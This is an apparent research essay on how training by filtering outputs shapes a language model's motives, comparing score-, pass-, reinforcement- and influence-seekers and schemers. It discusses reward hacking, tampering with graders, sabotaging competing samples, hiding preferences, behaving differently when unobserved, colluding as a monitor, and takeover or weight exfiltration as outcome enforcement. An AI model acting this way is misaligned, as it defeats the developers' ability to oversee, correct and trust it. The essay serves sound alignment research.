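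Gradient training, like evolution, moves in small steps, so it can't reach a policy that passes every time if all the policies on the way to it pass less often than the current one. This is one reason the argument "a model with trait X would pass more often, so training will produce trait X" is incomplete. The starting model has to produce the trait at least occasionally, and a series of small improvements has to lead to it. Training also tends to avoid fragile solutions, in which a slight error turns a pass into a failure, because the less competent versions that come first would fail.

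Training also differs from natural selection because every prompt uses the same weights. Selection on one herd doesn't change the cows in another, but training on one prompt changes a model's answers to others. In Countdown-Code, Qwen2.5-7B learned to cheat on number puzzles and then cheated on programming problems. One gene can similarly influence several traits, and Belyaev's foxes may be an example, but in a neural network this happens across all prompts.

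Fitness is also capped. An output's pass rate can't exceed 100%, whereas one animal can always have more offspring than another. As more outputs pass, the advantage any trait can confer shrinks. Suppose 1% of outputs have a trait that makes them pass 80% of the time, against 50% for the rest. If the model exactly reproduces the distribution of passing outputs each round, the trait reaches half of all outputs after 10 rounds. If the pass rates are 99% and 95%, it takes 112 rounds. Filtering pipelines usually run one to nine rounds, so a fixed threshold that most outputs already pass selects very weakly.

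Weighting survivors unequally can reintroduce something like family size. If the training code averages its loss over all the tokens in a batch, a survivor of 2,000 tokens has ten times the weight of one with 200, even though the filter treats both simply as passes.

### Who sets the standard

Crow and Kimura name two differences between natural selection and selection under human control. Breeders can select for any character they choose, while in nature the only criterion is the probability of surviving and leaving descendants. Breeders can also judge an animal by its relatives' performance as well as its own. A training filter resembles breeding in the first respect, since developers write the test or train the grader.

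In a prominent argument about AI risk, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, says that AI systems already meet Lewontin's conditions because companies copy and extend the successful ones. Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, so he expects advanced AI systems to become selfish and seek dominance.

Boudry and Friederich accept that Lewontin's conditions hold but reject Hendrycks's conclusion. The conditions cover both blind and deliberate selection, but selfishness tends to evolve only when selection is blind. Dog breeding meets all three conditions, yet breeders have produced many meek and obedient breeds, because they don't breed from dogs that bite. Boudry and Friederich call AI systems domesticated, meaning that people control their reproduction. They add that domesticated systems can still be dangerous, as fighting dogs are, and that systems able to copy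 themselves without supervision could evolve much as Hendrycks fears.

They also consider a system that understands the criteria and hides its selfishness to pass. They reply that this objection is nearly circular, because it assumes the system is already selfish. That answers the claim that natural selection is the origin of selfishness. It is less reassuring about a filter, since pre-training on human writing could give a system selfish tendencies, which would remain if the filter failed to remove them.

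Domestication is a reassuring comparison only to the extent that developers know what they are selecting. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder aims at a particular result, from unconscious selection, in which people change a breed without meaning to by keeping the animals they like best. A filter applies methodical selection to the property it tests, such as a correct final answer, and unconscious selection to everything else that tends to go with passing, including whatever the grader passes by mistake. The filter in Countdown-Code selected cheats through unconscious selection.

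In *The Selfish Machine*, a blog post about the paper, Boudry (2025) also concedes that domestication can be superficial. After thousands of years of breeding, cattle still struggle when a farmer tries to kill them. Breeding changed the traits breeders noticed and left others largely intact. A filter likewise does little to pre-trained tendencies that don't affect passing.

### The inference from human evolution

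Natural selection favoured the human ancestors who left the most descendants, yet few people try to leave as many as they can. Many use contraception, and few men donate sperm to have more children. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, describes organisms as executing adaptations rather than maximising fitness. Evolution gave people hunger, sexual desire and love for their children, which led to descendants in the conditions where they evolved, and people still act on these drives when they no longer have that effect. According to tailcalled's *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting*, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares use this history to argue that selecting for a target doesn't instil it. If the argument holds for filters, training on outputs that pass needn't produce a model that cares about passing.

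*Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) compares four definitions of fitness and concludes that, under each, fitness measures the intensity of selection, which is why biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without the word. In the Price equation, fitness is w and the traits are the various possible z. Selection acted on traits like a sweet tooth and parental love, and fitness measures how quickly each spread. Saying that evolution "selected for fitness" therefore doesn't identify any trait and gives no reason to expect that people would value fitness itself. In the same way, saying that "the filter selects for passing" gives the measure of selection but doesn't identify which of the model's traits spread.

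One reply is that selection can also act on the wish for descendants. Many people want children and grandchildren, and want them to thrive. If this wish is partly heritable and leads to larger families, selection will strengthen it. Contraception may speed this up, because it makes the number of children people have depend more on how many they want. On this view, selection has brought human aims only part of the way towards fitness, and more of it would bring them closer.

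The reply weakens the analogy without reversing it. Humans have evolved for a very long time without coming to pursue descendants single-mindedly, probably because Lewontin's first condition, variation, was not met. Until recently nobody had the concept of a gene or of genetic fitness, so no ancestor could have wanted to maximise fitness, and selection could not favour that desire. People could want children much earlier, and that wish is common.

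Humans are only one result of evolution, and tailcalled points out in a post that bacteria and trees arguably make up more of life than people do. This matters partly because bacteria and trees were also selected for fitness, yet they have no aims in any ordinary sense. A sample that included them would suggest that selection usually produces useful habits without any goal. The human case shows that strong selection can leave its criterion out of an organism's aims, but it can't show how often that happens, especially in a process that uses gradients and a standard written by designers.

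The most important difference may be that human ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness and so couldn't aim at it, whereas a language model has usually read about graders, reward and fine-tuning before the first filter runs. Some of its outputs may therefore already contain reasoning about how to pass, as many did in the perfect-labels study, and training on the outputs that pass can make that reasoning more common.

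## How would a model aiming to survive selection differ from one aiming at reward?

In training by filtering, a grader scores each output, a filter keeps or discards it, and fine-tuning on the kept outputs changes the weights. Developers then decide whether to release the new model. A model could aim to succeed at any of these stages. These aims usually call for the same behaviour, because a better answer tends to do better at every stage, but they call for different behaviour when doing well at one stage means doing worse at another.

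Here, a model aims at something if it favours the actions it expects to bring that thing about. This follows the account of motivation that Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris give in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). This definition doesn't imply that the model has feelings, a long-term plan or a separate part of the network that stores the goal.

### Four aims

- A score-seeker aims at a high score from the grader on the current task.
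- A pass-seeker aims to get its output through the filter.
- A reinforcement-seeker aims for training to strengthen its current actions as much as possible.
- An influence-seeker aims for its own tendencies to shape the behaviour of the deployed model.

Mallen and Shlegeris describe a causal chain for a coding agent. Its actions affect how many tests its code passes and how a reward model scores that code. Those results set the reward, which determines how much the tendencies behind the actions influence the deployed model. A fitness-seeker aims at that influence or at one of its close causes, so a model with any of the four aims in the list is a fitness-seeker. A reward-seeker is a fitness-seeker that aims at reward.

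A schemer aims to be selected only because the resulting influence would help it reach a further goal, such as long-term power. Mallen and Shlegeris also describe a "kludge", a bundle of narrower habits, such as one for each kind of grader, that together earn about as much reward.

In a later post, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), Mallen distinguishes three main kinds of fitness-seeker. A reward-on-the-episode seeker corresponds to the score-seeker, where an episode is a set of actions that share one reward. A deployment-influence seeker corresponds to the influence-seeker. A return-on-the-action seeker corresponds to the reinforcement-seeker. Basic policy-gradient methods reinforce the action at step t in proportion to its return,

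Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …,

where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With one reward at the end and no discounting, every action's return equals the episode's reward, so a return-on-the-action seeker and a reward-on-the-episode seeker behave alike. A filter on whole outputs doesn't separate them either, because all the actions in an output pass or fail together.

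A footnote about clipping in the post describes a model similar to the pass-seeker, which the post doesn't treat as a separate category. Clipping usually stops an action's probability from changing by more than about 20% in one training step, so beyond some point a higher return brings no further reinforcement. Mallen suggests that such training could favour a model that values return only up to a limit. Under a threshold filter, that limit is the cut-off, and a score just below it brings no reinforcement.

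Schemers and influence-seekers both aim to be deployed, but Mallen expects an influence-seeker to care about being selected during training and deployment, and a schemer to care about what happens in the years or decades afterwards. A schemer would also give up being selected if something else served its goal better, such as copying its weights to an outside computer or making a deal with the developers.

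### Six cases

The table shows what an idealised model with each aim would do if it knew how the filter worked. Mallen expects real models to have mixed motives.

| Case | Score-seeker | Pass-seeker | Reinforcement-seeker | Influence-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filter will drop a high-scoring output | Writes it anyway | Writes one that the filter will keep | Writes one that the filter will keep | Usually writes one that the filter will keep |
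| The output already meets the standard, and more effort would raise its score | Keeps working | Stops once the pass is secure | Stops, unless length affects the update | Turns to whatever else affects deployment |
| A sure pass competes with a gamble that has a higher average score | Gambles | Takes the sure pass | Takes the sure pass | Usually takes the sure pass |
| The filter keeps only the best of n samples | Maximises its own score | Tries to beat the other samples | Tries to beat the other samples | Wants a sample with its tendencies to win |
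| All n samples are identical | Works as usual | Has a 1/n chance, and gains by standing out | Gains little unless it differs | Accepts any winner |
| An honest test offers a high score at the price of not being deployed | Accepts | Accepts if the offer includes a pass | Accepts if the offer includes an update | Refuses |

In the earlier comparison of screening with penalties, a program that replaced its own tests earned 3.5 points, while the model's programs averaged about 1.1 early in training. Suppose the model knows that a monitor will screen out any program that replaces its tests. A score-seeker still replaces them, because the grader awards the points before the monitor acts, whereas a pass-seeker tries to solve the problem.

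The difference depends on what counts as reward. Mallen notes that a model aiming at the reward the training code uses would overwrite that number if a bug allowed it, even if the logged reward stayed low. Such a model gains nothing from an output that the training code ignores, so it would behave like the pass-seeker.

With a cut-off of 0.5, a score-seeker would try to improve an essay from 0.6 to 0.9, but a pass-seeker would gain little from doing so. A reinforcement-seeker would also consider how the training code weights survivors. If the code averages its loss over all the tokens in a batch, longer outputs have more total weight, so a model aiming to strengthen the output as a whole would add padding. If the code first averages within each output, each token in a 200-token survivor has ten times the weight of a token in a 2,000-token one, so a model aiming to strengthen each action would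 keep its outputs short.

In the earlier example where gambles succeeded 70% of the time, gambling scored 0.66 on average and the safe approach scored 0.6, but the safe approach always cleared the 0.5 cut-off. A score-seeker would therefore gamble, while a pass-seeker would choose the safe approach. An influence-seeker would usually choose the safe approach too, although a single failure would reduce its influence only slightly if many other surviving outputs reflected the same tendencies.

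**Competing samples.** Under best-of-n, a model aiming to survive selection gains when the other samples do worse. Suppose eight samples run on a shared machine and each is equally likely to be the best. A sample that crashes four of the others doubles its chance of winning from 1/8 to 1/4 without improving its own work. Mallen describes this as zero-sum reward-seeking and points out that GRPO would also reinforce a sample that sabotaged the others.

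A threshold removes this incentive for a pass-seeker, because the other samples don't affect whether an output passes. A reinforcement-seeker may still have it if the training code averages the survivors within each prompt, because a lone survivor then gets the prompt's whole weight, while one of four survivors gets a quarter.

When a model gives the same answer to an easy prompt every time, best-of-n keeps any given sample with probability 1/n, but the same text survives whichever sample it keeps. That is enough for an influence-seeker, because its tendencies survive with the text. A reinforcement-seeker gains almost nothing, because training can't raise the probability of an output that is already nearly certain.

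Identical samples could also all do the minimum. Best-of-8 would still keep one of eight equally poor answers, whereas a threshold would discard them all and GRPO would make no update. But this would be unstable. If the model makes more effort on one output in a hundred and those outputs score higher, three rounds of best-of-8 with exact learning raise their share from 1% to 8%, then 47%, then 99%.

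### Does a threshold leave slack for other purposes?

By the Price equation, a threshold filter doesn't favour habits that only raise scores already above the cut-off. It also doesn't select against habits that use the spare effort for something else, as long as the output still passes. A graded reward does select against them, because the same effort could have raised the score.

This slack exists whatever the model's aim, and even if it has none. A model that aims to pass the filter has a second kind of slack. Once its pass is secure, it has nothing more to gain from the task, so its other motives decide what it does next.

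Mallen bases a proposal on this effect in Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026). Developers would give the model nearly everything it wants that they can easily provide, as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. For a reward-seeker, that could mean a reward close to the maximum after every task, plus a small bonus for good work. The post compares the desire for reward to hunger. People with enough to eat can attend to other things, but many would lie or steal if that were the only way to get food.

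The effect of satisfying a model's desire for reward depends on its other motives. If the model mostly wants to help and its desire for reward is the main fault, satisfying that desire should improve its work on tasks that developers can't easily check. If 90% of its motivation is easy to satisfy and 10% is ambitious, satisfying the 90% leaves the ambitious motives to drive its behavior, though it would still be more averse to getting caught than a purely ambitious model. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a companion page to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point about people. Someone who has enough oxygen but always wants to improve the world still has preferences that nothing fully satisfies.

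In Mallen's proposal, developers would choose when to satisfy a model and would test it for ambitious motives first. A threshold filter could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Even when the model's other motives are harmless, the slack isn't always helpful. Mallen warns that a satisfied model might become lazier, for example giving up after its code fails the tests ten times.

Some filters leave less slack between passing and scoring as high as possible. EvolveSearch ranks its correct outputs by number of tool calls, so a model aiming to survive selection that knew the rule would keep searching after it had found the answer. Best-of-n leaves little slack as long as the model keeps trying to score higher on its other samples.

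### Why a capped reward need not produce a modest aim

The slack argument assumes that a model can be sure of passing. Suppose instead that the grader adds normally distributed error to each score, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the cut-off is 0.5.

| True quality of the output | Chance of passing | Gain from the last 0.1 of quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 84.1% | |
| 0.7 | 97.7% | 13.6 points |
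| 0.8 | 99.87% | 2.1 points |
| 0.9 | 99.997% | 0.13 points |

Each improvement adds the same amount to the average score but less and less to the chance of passing. The gain never reaches zero, so a model that maximises its chance of passing always has some reason to do more, unless the effort has a downside. The model could also raise that chance by studying the grader, tampering with it or stopping people from overruling it.

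Mallen calls the extreme case "outcome enforcement" in Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026). A model may want something developers could easily provide, but if it becomes capable enough, taking control could be the most reliable way to make sure it gets it. Mallen doubts whether reward on a single episode would directly motivate a model to take over the world, because the goal is so limited. But people are unpredictable, and a model that wanted lasting assurance might not trust them to keep providing the reward.

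Capping the benefit of a high score makes long shots less attractive. Suppose honest work earns a score of 1, and tampering with the grader would earn 1,000 if it worked and 0 if it failed. A score-seeker that maximises its average score would tamper if the chance of success were above 0.1%. A pass-seeker benefits equally from a score of 1 and a score of 1,000, so it would tamper only if that were more likely to produce a pass than honest work.

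Mallen gives a similar condition for when developers are satisfying a model's wants. If the model has no other unintended wants, it shouldn't attempt a takeover while its estimated chance of success is below the share of its wants that developers satisfy, multiplied by its confidence that they will keep their word. With a share of 0.99 and a confidence of 0.95, the limit is about 94%. The model could still attempt a takeover if it doubts the developers, which lowers the limit, or if it overestimates its chance of success.

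The protection is weakest on hard tasks. If honest work passes 99% of the time, a pass-seeker has little to gain from cheating, but if honest work passes 5% of the time, a cheat with a 10% chance of passing is the better choice. In Countdown-Code, OpenAI's o4-mini faced a similar choice on puzzles it couldn't solve, where only a cheat could pass. It occasionally cheated, but we can't tell from this which aim, if any, it had.

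A model could also have a more modest aim and stop once it was, say, 99% sure of passing. Filtering barely favours a maximiser over this model. If the modest model passes 99% of the time and the maximiser 99.9%, and they start with equal shares, the maximiser's share is only 52% after ten rounds of exact learning. A capped reward therefore allows a modest aim but does little to produce one, and it puts almost no pressure on a model to go beyond it.

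### When the aims lead to the same behaviour

If developers train on every high-scoring output, a high score is enough to pass, so a score-seeker and a pass-seeker no longer conflict over dropped outputs. If the filter uses a cut-off, they still differ on how much extra effort to make and which gambles to take, because the filter treats all scores above the cut-off alike.

The remaining differences between aiming to survive selection and aiming at reward disappear under Russo's random filter, where the chance of passing equals the average score. They also disappear with a pass/fail grader if no later rule removes outputs. In either case, a reinforcement-seeker would also behave the same way if every survivor has equal weight and the output's length doesn't matter.

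An influence-seeker can still act differently from a reward-seeker, because selection continues after the filter. Developers compare versions of a model on tests kept out of training and deploy the one they prefer. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that a strict reward-seeker is no longer the best-adapted model, since the tests may reveal that it behaves harmfully to get reward. Influence-seekers and schemers have a reason to behave well in the tests, so this second stage of selection can favour them if developers can't identify them.

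### Honest tests

An honest test offers a model reward for doing something undesirable and tells it the truth about the consequences. In Mallen's version, developers put the model in an isolated container, give it full control of its own weights and training process, and watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. The model should understand that developers may refuse to deploy it if it does. A reward-seeker that cares only about the current episode would maximise its reward anyway, while an influence-seeker or a schemer would hold back to protect its chances of deployment.

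Changing the offer could separate the other aims too. Developers could offer a maximum score with no training afterwards, which would attract only a score-seeker. They could instead offer to fine-tune an isolated copy on the model's output, regardless of its score, and then delete the copy. That would attract a pass-seeker or a reinforcement-seeker, and a choice between one such update and ten would help tell those two apart. An influence-seeker would refuse all of these offers, because none of them affects the deployed model.

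The main weakness is that the model may not believe the offer. It might expect developers to interrupt it as soon as it misbehaves and then train against the behaviour. Mallen suggests that developers could build a reputation for honesty or train the model to trust them, but these approaches may not work. A reward-seeker might also refuse because it has learned a general habit of avoiding anything that could get it removed.

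Accepting is therefore much stronger evidence than refusing. Suppose developers think there is a 60% chance that a model has none of these aims, a 20% chance that it is a score-seeker and a 20% chance that it is an influence-seeker or a schemer. A score-seeker believes the offer and accepts half the time, and the others always refuse. If the model refuses, the chances become 67%, 11% and 22%. Refusal makes a score-seeker less likely and the aims that are harder to detect slightly more likely.

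Developers can make matters worse by discarding every model that accepts, or by training against accepting, because this favours models that don't believe the tests or that want deployment. Mallen expects the resulting models to be just as misaligned (pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) but harder to catch.

### Other ways to tell the aims apart

Developers could also have a copy of the model monitor its work. A reward-on-the-episode seeker has no obvious reason to cover for another copy, since the monitor is rewarded for reporting misbehaviour. An influence-seeker might stay silent if it expected a report to end the deployment of every copy. This test would stop working if the model could misbehave in ways that developers couldn't recognise, because a reward-seeking monitor wouldn't expect a reward for reporting that misbehaviour.

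Behaviour in deployment is harder to interpret, because it isn't clear what a score-seeker would do without a grader. It might act as though it were in training regardless of the evidence, or its other motives might take over as it became more confident that nobody was scoring it. A model that changed its behaviour when it thought it was unobserved could therefore be a score-seeker or a schemer.

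Asking a model what it wants has limited value. Mallen explained the proposal about cheap preferences to Claude Opus 4.6 and offered it either a certain charity donation or a chance of getting whatever cheap thing it most wanted. It generally denied having preferences of its own. A model with no such preferences would give this answer, but so would one that hid its preferences because it expected developers to disapprove.

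A more systematic method changes what a model believes about its grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a model on synthetic documents such as news articles and textbooks. One copy's documents described graders that reward one coding style and developers who prefer another. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The grader gap is the difference between how often the two copies use a given style. If the first copy writes 70% of its programs in the style its grader rewards, and the second copy, whose grader penalises that style, uses it in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points towards the graders' preference.

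The team checked the method on models with known tendencies, including versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, that they had trained to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version most strongly favoured the party it had been trained to please. A version that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack had an average grader gap of 86 points for one style, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

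A large gap shows that a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, but Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking doesn't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect another goal. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also limits its claims to the situations they tested, starting with coding.

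The same method could separate score-seekers from pass-seekers. The documents for one copy of the model would describe a grader that gives its highest scores to programs in one style and a filter that keeps only programs in the other. The documents for the second copy would swap the styles. A score-seeker would write in the style that scores highest, and a pass-seeker would write in the style that passes the filter. Separating influence-seekers from pass-seekers would need a third set of documents that describe which models developers choose to deploy.

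Neither beliefs nor offers help much if the model treats every situation as a possible trick. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that came to favour hints about reward over direct instructions during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities. OpenAI reports that by the end of such training, a model's reasoning about the tests had become so elaborate that researchers sometimes couldn't tell whether it thought it was in training or in an evaluation. Such a model might refuse an honest test for reasons unrelated to wanting deployment.

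## Does training by filtering produce such an aim?

A filter keeps outputs regardless of why the model wrote them, so an answer meant to help the user has the same effect on training as an identical answer meant to please the grader. Whether filtering makes a model aim to pass therefore depends on what else fine-tuning strengthens along with the text, and on how common that aim was beforehand. Most arguments on the subject concern reinforcement learning with a graded reward, and some of them change when the method is a filter.

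### Reward as a builder of habits

Alex Turner, an AI researcher who later worked on the perfect-labels study, argued in 2022 that agents trained with policy gradients won't generally come to value reward. In this kind of training, reward is a number in the update rule that strengthens whatever computation led to the action. If developers reward a robot for putting litter in a bin, the update strengthens its responses to litter and bins, because its network was processing them when it acted. Even if the robot later works out that pressing the developers' reward button would cause an update, Turner sees no reason for it to press the button, because training never strengthened a decision made for the sake of reward.

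Turner disputes the common argument that training must produce agents that aim at reward because it selects for high reward. Turner argues that selecting for reward equally selects for everything that reliably goes with it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours "reach the goal" and "reach red things" as much as "get reward". An agent that already cares about litter also has a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it would change what the agent cares about.

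This argument applies at least as strongly to a filter, because fine-tuning on outputs that pass doesn't use a reward at all. Its weak point is its assumption about what the agent was thinking. Turner originally held that an early agent had no more reason to think "this will earn reward" than "this will make the wall blue". In 2025 Turner conceded that pre-training on human text makes thoughts about earning reward possible from the start, and that only experiments can settle how much they matter.

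Language models write out much of their reasoning, so fine-tuning on outputs that pass the filter also reinforces any thoughts about graders in those outputs. If 5% of outputs contain such thoughts and pass 1.2 times as often as the rest, one round of training that exactly reproduces the mix of passing outputs raises their share to about 6%. If they pass equally often, the share stays at 5%. So Turner's argument gives a good reason to doubt that filtering creates an aim from nothing, but it doesn't rule out that filtering spreads an aim the model already sometimes has.

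### Networks that learn to pursue reward

Critics reply that the training algorithm and the trained network can work differently. An algorithm that only strengthens past behaviour can produce a network that pursues reward. The standard example is a choice between two levers, where only the left one gives a reward. A simple network with no input learns to pull left. If the developers stop training and swap the levers, it keeps pulling left and gets no reward.

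Suppose the network can see its past rewards and has trained through many such swaps. After a swap, it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches, even though its weights are now fixed. It has learned a procedure that tracks which lever gives reward. That procedure pursues reward, although the algorithm that produced it had no model of the levers.

Whether a filter would favour the second, adaptive network depends on the filter's standard. Suppose each run has 20 pulls and the levers swap after the tenth. The fixed network earns 10 and the adaptive one 15. A graded reward always favours the adaptive network. A threshold of 12 keeps only the adaptive network's runs, but a threshold of 8 keeps both networks' runs and so doesn't select between them. Best-of-*n* favours the adaptive network whenever a group contains runs from both.

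The example requires a reward that the network can see while it is acting. A model that writes one answer and stops doesn't see one, but a coding agent that runs its tests and reads the results does. Such an agent can learn to act on those results, and may do the same with a new kind of result after training.

The disagreement is partly about which system optimises the score. Best-of-*n* searches for the highest-scoring output, so the combined system of model, grader and selection rule optimises the score, but the model itself needn't represent it. Similarly, the tree search for Hex looked for winning moves, while the apprentice network only imitated them.

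### Selection and starting likelihood

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* combines the two positions. Mallen and Shlegeris predict a model's motives from how strongly each motive causes its own selection and how likely it was for other reasons, which they call implicit priors. They compare this to Bayesian reasoning, in which evidence updates a starting probability, and for a filter the comparison is almost literal. Under exact learning, the prior is the starting share of outputs that come from a motive, the likelihood is the motive's pass rate, and the posterior is its share of the outputs that pass.

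Suppose that intended motives drive 60% of a model's outputs, a kludge of narrow habits drives 35%, and an aim at being selected drives 5%. The grader has flaws, so outputs driven by the intended motives pass slightly less often than the others, and the pass rates stay fixed.

| Motive | Pass rate | Start | After 9 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 90% | 60% | 51% | 13% |
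| Kludge | 93% | 35% | 40% | 40% |
| Fitness-seeking | 97% | 5% | 8% | 47% |

Published filtering pipelines run at most about nine rounds, and after nine rounds the starting shares still decide most of the outcome. After fifty, the pass rates matter more. Mallen similarly argues that many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without some of the hacks that reward would favour, because they never tried them.

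One general motive may take fewer parameters to store than many special ones, which would make fitness-seeking and scheming more likely at the start than a kludge. Many long-term goals would lead a model to scheme, so there are more ways to be a schemer than a fitness-seeker. But following habits takes less reasoning than working out what a grader would score highly, so pressure for short outputs would favour a kludge of habits. A kludge does badly, however, on new tasks for which the model has no habit, and a model that can work out what would score well on those tasks is reinforced for doing so.

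Mallen adds that a schemer which only ever needs to pursue reward during training might lose its further goal, because training never exercises the parts of the network that hold it. A filter can make this loss more likely. STaR and DeepSeek's R1 pipeline fine-tune the original pre-trained model on the surviving outputs, so the next model inherits the text but not the weights that held the goal. An aim that appears openly in the reasoning passes on easily, but a long-term goal that never appears in a surviving output could reach the new model only through subliminal learning. That can't be ruled out here, because subliminal learning works best between copies of one model.

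Fine-tuning may also change a model's beliefs instead of its aims. Mallen gives the example of a model that loses reward because it refuses to hard-code a test's expected answer. Training might teach it to want to pass tests by any means, or to believe that developers want hard-coded answers. Both changes look alike in training, but a model with the false belief would stop hard-coding answers if developers convinced it that they didn't want them.

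Developers can raise the fitness of the intended motives by fixing the grader, or by rewriting the training instructions to permit what the grader rewards, so that a model no longer loses reward by following instructions. Redwood Research cites the second technique, inoculation prompting, as a reason fitness-seekers are far from certain to arise. A filter pipeline that uses it should keep the permissive instruction in the stored examples, because deleting such an instruction increased reward hacking in the perfect-labels study.

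The model is weakest if early events determine later ones. An agent that gets caught and penalised for a hack early in training may never try a subtler version that would have succeeded. A filter doesn't penalise the hack, which becomes less common only as other outputs become more common, so the subtler version has more time to appear.

Selection also can't act on a motive that never affects the model's outputs. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* treats exploration as central because it determines which motives the reward function evaluates. Best-of-*n* tries more motives than STaR, which makes a single attempt without sampling.

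*Alignment by Socialization (2026)*, a theoretical paper, covers training loops that carry rewarded copies of an agent into the next round and drop the others. It summarises this procedure by how often each action earns reward in each situation. Two motives that lead to the same actions in every training situation earn reward equally often, so selection can't favour one over the other. In a sandbox where an automated scorer checks only whether the agent completed the task, doing the task earns reward in every situation, so the agent gets no practice at recognising when it shouldn't do it.

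### Why varied training could favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, uses a toy model to ask when a general aim at reward would beat task-specific habits that earn the same marks. It divides outputs into those in which the model reasons about reward and acts on that reasoning, and those in which it doesn't. On each type of task, the average reward is

R = p·S + (1 − p)·L,

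where p is the share of reward-seeking outputs, S is their average reward and L is the average reward of the others. L is called the local skill because it consists of habits that work on one type of task and may not help with another. The result depends on three properties:

- **Skill gap.** This is S − L, the advantage that reasoning about reward gives at a particular moment.
- **Learnability.** This is how quickly each skill improves with training. A skill also improves faster when more of the outputs use it.
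- **Transfer.** This is how far progress on one type of task carries over to others, both for the skills and for the tendency to reason about reward.

With one type of task, reward-seeking can win over the local skill if it starts with an advantage and the local skill doesn't catch up too soon. It can also win from an equal start if its own skill improves much faster. If it starts rare, though, nearly all the practice goes to the local skill.

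With several types of task of similar difficulty, the model behaves as if there were one task on which whatever transfers between types is easier to learn. If reasoning about reward transfers well and local skills hardly transfer, adding types favours reward-seeking, and with enough types it dominates by the end of training. Each tenfold cut in the starting share of reward-seeking multiplies the number of types needed by roughly the same factor. Simulations with up to 10,000 types of varying similarity gave the same pattern.

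The same reasoning applies to a filter if pass rates replace rewards. Suppose 1% of outputs reason about the grader, and these pass 60% of the time in every round. The rest, which follow habits, pass 40% of the time at first, and each round of training on a single type of task raises their pass rate by 15 percentage points. If the model learns to reproduce exactly the mix of outputs that passed, the share that reason about the grader rises to 1.6% after two rounds. By then the habitual outputs pass 70% of the time, so the share falls back to 1% after four rounds.

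If the same amount of training is spread over 20 types of task, each local skill gets a twentieth of the practice and improves by only 0.75 points a round. The reasoning about the grader still carries over fully between types, so the reward-seeking share reaches 17% after nine rounds and 58% after twenty.

A threshold filter would stop this growth once both kinds of output always pass, because the skill gap would then be zero. Best-of-*n* could continue it as long as reasoning about the grader helped an output outrank the others. Many filtering stages in current pipelines cover varied tasks but run only once. In the example, one round raises the share from 1% to 1.5%.

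*Physics of RL* leaves out factors that could reverse its result. It assumes that improving at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help the reward-seeking outputs. Its author calls this assumption unrealistic, and it makes reward-seeking harder to reach. The theoretical model also includes no penalty for reasoning about reward. One commenter objects that if reward-seeking depends on the local skill in each task, a language model would do better to improve that skill directly. Another points out that generality doesn't distinguish reward-seeking from useful abilities, since arithmetic also works on many tasks. The post recommends testing the theoretical model on small language models with deliberate skill gaps, because the many factors in a real training run would be hard to separate.

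Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, addresses the wider question of why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Its formal framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test arguments that have so far been mostly verbal. If they can identify which pressure spreads a misaligned trait, developers can change that pressure instead of suppressing the trait itself. The team checked the framework on several reinforcement-learning pipelines and models.

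### How a filter treats rare motives

Policy gradients and filters can give different results when a motive is rare, or when two motives earn the same reward. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses a policy with an adjustable score for each option, like the four-answer example. The update to an option's score is proportional to its probability multiplied by its advantage, which is its reward minus the average. If options *a* and *b* have the same reward r, and the average is r̄, then

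rate of change of log(πₐ / π_b) = (πₐ − π_b) · (r − r̄).

This is positive whenever *a* is more common than *b* and some other option does worse. The more common option's lead then grows, as a common correct answer's does under GRPO.

Geodesic applies this to motives. An "aligned" motive and a "misaligned" one complete the training task equally well, while an ineffective one usually fails. Outside training, the misaligned motive leads to bad behaviour. Runs with different starting mixtures of these motives show the same progress on the training task but behave differently afterwards. A developer watching the reward couldn't tell them apart.

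If a model learns exactly from the outputs that pass a filter, the ratio of the aligned motive to the misaligned one stays the same, because both pass equally often. In the table, the aligned motive starts out three times as common as the misaligned one. The table compares the two methods at the point where the ineffective motive has fallen to 1%.

| | Ineffective | Aligned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
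| Start | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Policy gradient | 1% | 96.5% | 2.5% |
| Filter with exact learning | 1% | 74% | 25% |

If the starting shares of the two motives were reversed, the policy gradient would give the misaligned motive a 96.5% share and the filter would give it 74%. In this toy model, policy gradients amplify the majority motive and filtering preserves the mixture. Filtering is worse than policy gradients if the model starts out mostly well-intentioned, and better if it doesn't. The difference is less clear with small samples. In Geodesic's finite-sample simulations, runs from the same starting point ended with different dominant motives depending on the first few draws, and the mixture drifts under filtering too.

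The toy models also disagree about how long a rare motive takes to spread. The *Beam Model Technical Report (2026)* borrows from population genetics to forecast how behaviours change when a model goes through GRPO. It uses a behaviour's prevalence after supervised fine-tuning and its advantage under the reward function. If a share π of outputs shows the behaviour, and g is the gap in normalised advantage between outputs with and without it, the log-odds of the behaviour rise at a rate proportional to

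g · π(1 − π).

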